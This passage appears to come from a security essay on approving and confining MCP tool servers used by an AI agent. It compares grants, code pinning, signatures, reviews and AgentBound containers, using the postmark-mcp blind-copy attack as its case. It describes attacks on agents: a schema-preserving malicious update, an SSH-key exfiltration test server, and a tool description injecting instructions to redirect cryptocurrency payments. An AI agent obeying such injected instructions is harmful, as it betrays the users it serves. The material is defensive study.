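If the Friday agent had used this package, the gate would have found the team's address in `to`, no `cc` and a valid grant. The rules for schema changes wouldn't have helped either. Ameur and colleagues tested an attack that changed a tool's behaviour but kept its schema identical, and it succeeded under every rule they compared, including one that pinned the tool's definition.

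### From permission to authority

The argument for granting a capability separately from choosing its implementation has a gap here. The same permitted call can have different effects depending on which code receives it and what that code can access, as with the two mail providers compared earlier.

Let v be one release of the mail server, x a call that grant g permits, and E_v(x) everything that v does in response. The company wants

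E_v(x) ⊆ Allowed(g), for every permitted call x

where Allowed(g) is, as before, the set of effects that the grant covers. The gate examines x, but it never sees E_v(x). Without studying the code, the company can only be sure that

E_v(x) ⊆ Upper(v)

because v can't do more than its access permits. One way to close the gap is to cut that access until Upper(v) ⊆ Allowed(g). The effects then stay within the grant whatever the code does. The alternative is to examine v and conclude that this particular code stays within the grant, although it could do more. That conclusion covers only v, and it lapses when another release takes v's place.

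Miller's bounds differ in the same way. TA assumes that every program is hostile, while BA relies on how particular programs behave. Ameur and colleagues proved that a chain of accepted updates can't enlarge a tool's effects, but their proof also relies on behaviour. It assumes that the server never does more than the approved argument values permit, and a hidden blind copy breaks that assumption.

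A grant that is independent of the implementation therefore limits effects only if something also limits what the implementation itself can access, and often nothing does. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that MCP applications frequently have excessive privileges and use sensitive system resources without proper justification. Even Agent libOS, which checks every call, runs local servers as ordinary code under the host's account.

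### The case for approving the exact code

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view, that authorization must apply to the specific code somebody examined. In all seven agent frameworks they tested, updated code ran under the approval the user had given the earlier version. They call this the tool update gap.

Under the rule Kan and colleagues propose, any change to a tool's code ends its approval until somebody examines the new version. They reason that people come to trust a tool by looking at particular code, but the approval is usually tied to a name that stays the same when the code changes. Asking the user to confirm each call is no substitute for examining the code, because confirming a call tells the user nothing about the code behind it. A maintainer's good record is no substitute either. Kan and colleagues mention XZ Utils, a widely used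 compression library for Linux, where a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor.

The rule would have worked well against `postmark-mcp`. A company that had approved version 1.0.15 would have kept running it while a reviewer checked the one line added in version 1.0.16.

### What pins, signatures and reviews prove

The client can enforce such a rule by computing a hash of the code and refusing to run it if the hash differs from the approved one. A matching hash proves that the code is identical to what the company approved, but not that the code is safe. A company that first installed `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.16 would have pinned malicious code.

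The hash also has to cover the server's dependencies, including indirect ones. An npm project often has far more indirect dependencies than direct ones, and its developer doesn't choose their versions. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how npm projects' dependencies changed over 12 months. For projects with 498 or more dependencies in total, pinning only the direct ones increased exposure to malicious updates, which the paper attributes to how npm selects versions. Such projects made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the paper's data.

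A lock file, which records the version of every dependency, avoids this problem for the application that uses it. But npm ignores a package's lock file when somebody installs that package as a dependency, so the mail server's developer can't set the versions for everyone else. The company has to lock or hash the complete installation itself. According to estimates by He and colleagues, pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen packages would reduce the average spread of malicious updates across npm by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass their pinned versions on to their users, the reduction could reach 75%.

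Signatures and build provenance are evidence of where a package came from. Sigstore is an open-source system that links a signature to a publisher's identity. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that covers provenance, the record of the source code and build process that produced a package. Together they can expose a package that someone substituted or re-signed on its way to the user, but not a legitimate publisher who turns malicious. Kan and colleagues write that hashes and attestations "certify which code runs, never what it does". Attested admission of servers has the same limit.

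A valid signature from the developer of `postmark-mcp` would not have distinguished version 1.0.15 from version 1.0.16. A company that required Postmark's signature would have rejected the package from the start. For this to work, the company must know which publisher to expect and do without any package whose publisher doesn't sign.

A code review examines what the software will do, but it takes time and produces false alarms. In Kan and colleagues' tests, a language model reviewed an update in about 18 seconds for less than half a US cent. An audit that ran the tool in isolation and watched its operations took 113 seconds on average and cost about 0.7 cents. Both are cheap enough to run on every release. But a reviewer can miss something, and an audit detects only the behaviour that its test inputs and environment trigger.

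A company that reviews only large changes to save effort can miss dangerous small ones. The attack through `postmark-mcp` took only one line. Kan and colleagues tried a filter that accepts a new file if it is similar enough to the approved one. The strict setting that stopped all three of their harmful updates also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones.

### The delay of security fixes

Pinning a version blocks fixes as well as attacks. If version 1.0.15 has a flaw that outsiders can exploit, a company that has pinned it stays vulnerable until someone approves the fix. He et al. found that pinning left projects with more vulnerable and outdated dependencies.

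People are slow to install fixes even without a deliberate pin. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that nearly a quarter of packages still relied on vulnerable or outdated versions, and that slow adoption of fixes was a main cause of long exposure. It also reported a median of 59 months between the first vulnerable release and the fix. That period may include years when nobody knew about the flaw, so a pin can't be responsible for most of it.

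*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, a package system for Java. Projects mostly adopted fixes through routine updates, whether or not anyone had announced a flaw. Most of the delay came before anyone opened a request to update. Delays were shortest in projects where Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, proposed each new version as it appeared, but few projects used that feature. A company can combine this feature with a pin, so that software proposes each update promptly and a person decides whether to accept it.

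Another compromise is to wait before installing new releases. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes how Dependabot and several package managers, including npm, introduced waiting periods in 2025 and 2026 to slow the spread of malicious releases. The Hacker News reported on `postmark-mcp` in the same month as the bad release, so a two-week wait would have been enough. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in time. It also delays security fixes unless the company exempts them, and an attacker could use that exemption by describing a malicious release as a fix.

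He and colleagues note that malicious updates are rarer than ordinary vulnerabilities but can cause immediate harm, whereas many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit. That favours some delay in updating a tool that handles private mail. None of these works measured how these risks compare for MCP servers, which may be easier to exploit than most packages because agents pass them text from strangers.

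### AgentBound: permission manifests for MCP servers

Confinement limits what a server can do even if nobody recognises a bad release. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies it to MCP servers. A manifest lists the kinds of access a server needs. A program called AgentBox then runs the server, with no changes to its code, in a container, an isolated environment where it can use only what the manifest and the user allow.

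The researchers call the manifest's entries capabilities, but an entry such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` is a category of access, not a right that anyone holds. To choose the categories, they collected 16 uses of agents from the research literature and matched the actions each use required to Android permissions. They then removed the permissions that make sense only on a phone and added desktop functions such as running commands. This left fewer than twenty categories, covering files, the system, networks, devices such as cameras, and a few others.

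A category of access is still broad, so the user narrows it when the server starts. A file server that needs to read files gets one directory, and a web server that needs network access gets particular addresses. If a server requests a kind of access its manifest doesn't list, AgentBox blocks it. A mail server's manifest would probably list outgoing network access and reading environment variables, which are settings that often hold passwords. The user would limit these to the mail service's address and the one variable that holds its key.

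Few developers will write a manifest unprompted, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. One model wrote five drafts from each server's code and documentation, and a second model merged them. This cost $99.25, including a comparison run with Android's own list of permissions. According to the manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them. A server that can read files and use the network can leak a file, so for most servers the protection comes mainly from the narrower limits that the user sets.

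The paper reports that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this means only 17 out of 21. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about three quarters never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and were not counted. In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each, making 816 yes-or-no decisions. The models agreed with 787 of them (96.4%) and matched the whole manifest for 28 servers. Many of these decisions must have been easy, since few servers need a camera or Bluetooth. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were entries that the models had left out. These errors are safer than granting too much access, which may go unnoticed, because a server that lacks access it needs will fail visibly.

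To test enforcement, the researchers wrote a server that steals the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. Without a container, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access restricted, it couldn't read the key. They also tried four malicious servers from earlier research and ten deliberately vulnerable servers from a public collection. AgentBound blocked nine attacks, including one by a map server that replaced Google's address with an attacker's.

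The attacks that got through used only access the server was supposed to have. One exploited a flaw in a server's database queries. In another, the description of a tool for telling the time contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which the model would make with a different tool. The researchers wrote the manifests for the ten vulnerable servers by hand during the tests, so the result depends partly on their skill.

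The containers add little delay. Servers took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, and each operation took 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. A more serious drawback is that the protection depends on the container software and the operating system's kernel being sound. AgentBox also installs the server's package before it turns on the network limits, so code that runs during installation could contact any address.

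AgentBound would have prevented `postmark-mcp` from reading unrelated files or connecting to the outsider's server. It probably wouldn't have stopped the blind copies, which travelled through the mail service the package was supposed to use. Stopping those would take a limit on recipients, which a list of permitted network addresses can't provide. Bühler and colleagues expect developers to distribute each manifest with the server. An update could therefore arrive with a broader manifest, which the company should check against the grant before accepting it.

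### Do the two positions conflict?

Checking the code and granting the capability separately conflict less than they appear to. Kan and colleagues call proof of the code's identity "insufficient" and want the tool's operations confined as well. A company that makes the grant separately can still examine the code.

The confusion comes from using one approval for two decisions. A manager can decide whether the agent may mail the team, but deciding whether version 1.0.16 may deliver that mail takes someone who can read the code. If the single approval lapses with every release, the manager has to keep confirming a decision that hasn't changed. If it stays valid across releases, it ends up covering code that nobody has examined, which is the tool update gap.

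The argument from Upper(v) and Kan and colleagues' rule lead to different decisions about unexamined releases that run under tight confinement. By the argument from Upper(v), such a release can't exceed the grant, so a company could let it run. Under Kan and colleagues' rule, the company couldn't. For a weather tool with no secrets and access to one public website, examining every new release seems excessive. The rule makes more sense when the company can't restrict the tool's access enough, for example because a mail service only issues keys to the whole account, or when a tool can do serious harm within its grant.

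Nobody can apply the rule literally to remote services, because the provider can replace the code at any time and the company can't inspect or hash what runs on the provider's computers. The company has to either avoid the service or rely on the provider's word.

### A combined design for the Friday report

The company can keep the two decisions in separate records and add confinement. The manager's grant permits the agent to send mail to the team's list until the project ends in December. A register lists the releases that the company has admitted for this grant, each with its publisher, its reviewer, and a hash of its code and dependencies. A call x may run on release v only if

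Run(x, v) ≡ Allow(x) ∧ H(v) ∈ R(g) ∧ Upper(v) ⊆ Allowed(g)

Allow(x) is the gate's rule for calls, H(v) is the hash of release v, and R(g) is the register for grant g. Upper(v) now means what release v can reach from inside its container.

To satisfy the last condition, the container has no access to the user's files and no password for the mail account. It can connect only to a small mail relay that the company runs. The relay holds the password and accepts a message only if every recipient, including those in blind copy, is listed in the grant.

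Suppose version 1.0.16 comes out. Its hash isn't in the register, so the agent keeps using 1.0.15 while someone reviews the new code. If the reviewer misses the extra line and admits the release, the next report reaches the relay with an outsider among its recipients, and the relay refuses it. The team doesn't get its report that Friday, but the error message contains the outsider's address, so the company finds out about the attack.

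| Event | Grant | Admission | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release corrects a spelling | Unchanged | Brief review | Unchanged |
| A release fixes a security flaw | Unchanged | Urgent review | Limits what an attacker can do with the old release |
| A release adds a hidden recipient | Unchanged | Refusal, if the reviewer notices | The relay refuses the message |
| The company changes to another local mail server | Unchanged | Full check of the publisher and code | New container, same relay |
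| The team wants to copy in a contractor | The manager decides | Not needed | The relay's list follows the decision |
| The project ends | Expires | Not needed | The relay stops accepting messages |

Confinement also makes both pinning and prompt updates less risky. If the server can reach only the relay, a flaw in either the old or the new release does less damage, so the company can take a few days to review an update, or admit an urgent fix after a shorter review.

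The design requires the company to write and maintain the relay, and a mistake there would undermine the rest of the design. But the relay has one simple job and should rarely change, so it is easier to examine thoroughly than every release of the mail server. Updates to the relay need the same care as updates to the gate.

### What still gets through

A malicious release can misuse the access it was granted. It could insert a false figure or a link to a fake login page into the report, and the relay would deliver the altered report because the recipients are correct. The gate could give the relay a hash of the approved text so that the relay can reject altered messages, but this would also block messages from a server that legitimately adds formatting or a signature.

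The mail server can also return text to the agent, and a confirmation might contain an instruction to use another tool. The server's container has no control over that tool, so only the grants for the agent's other tools limit what the agent can do next, as with the payments in Bühler and colleagues' tests.

A remote service is the hardest case because an outside company that delivers the mail gets every report in full, and neither the container nor the relay can control what it does with them. A local server has the same problem if the relay passes its messages to an outside delivery company. A contract may forbid misuse, but the Friday team would have trouble detecting a breach. The team can instead deliver the mail through its own system or keep confidential entries out of the report.
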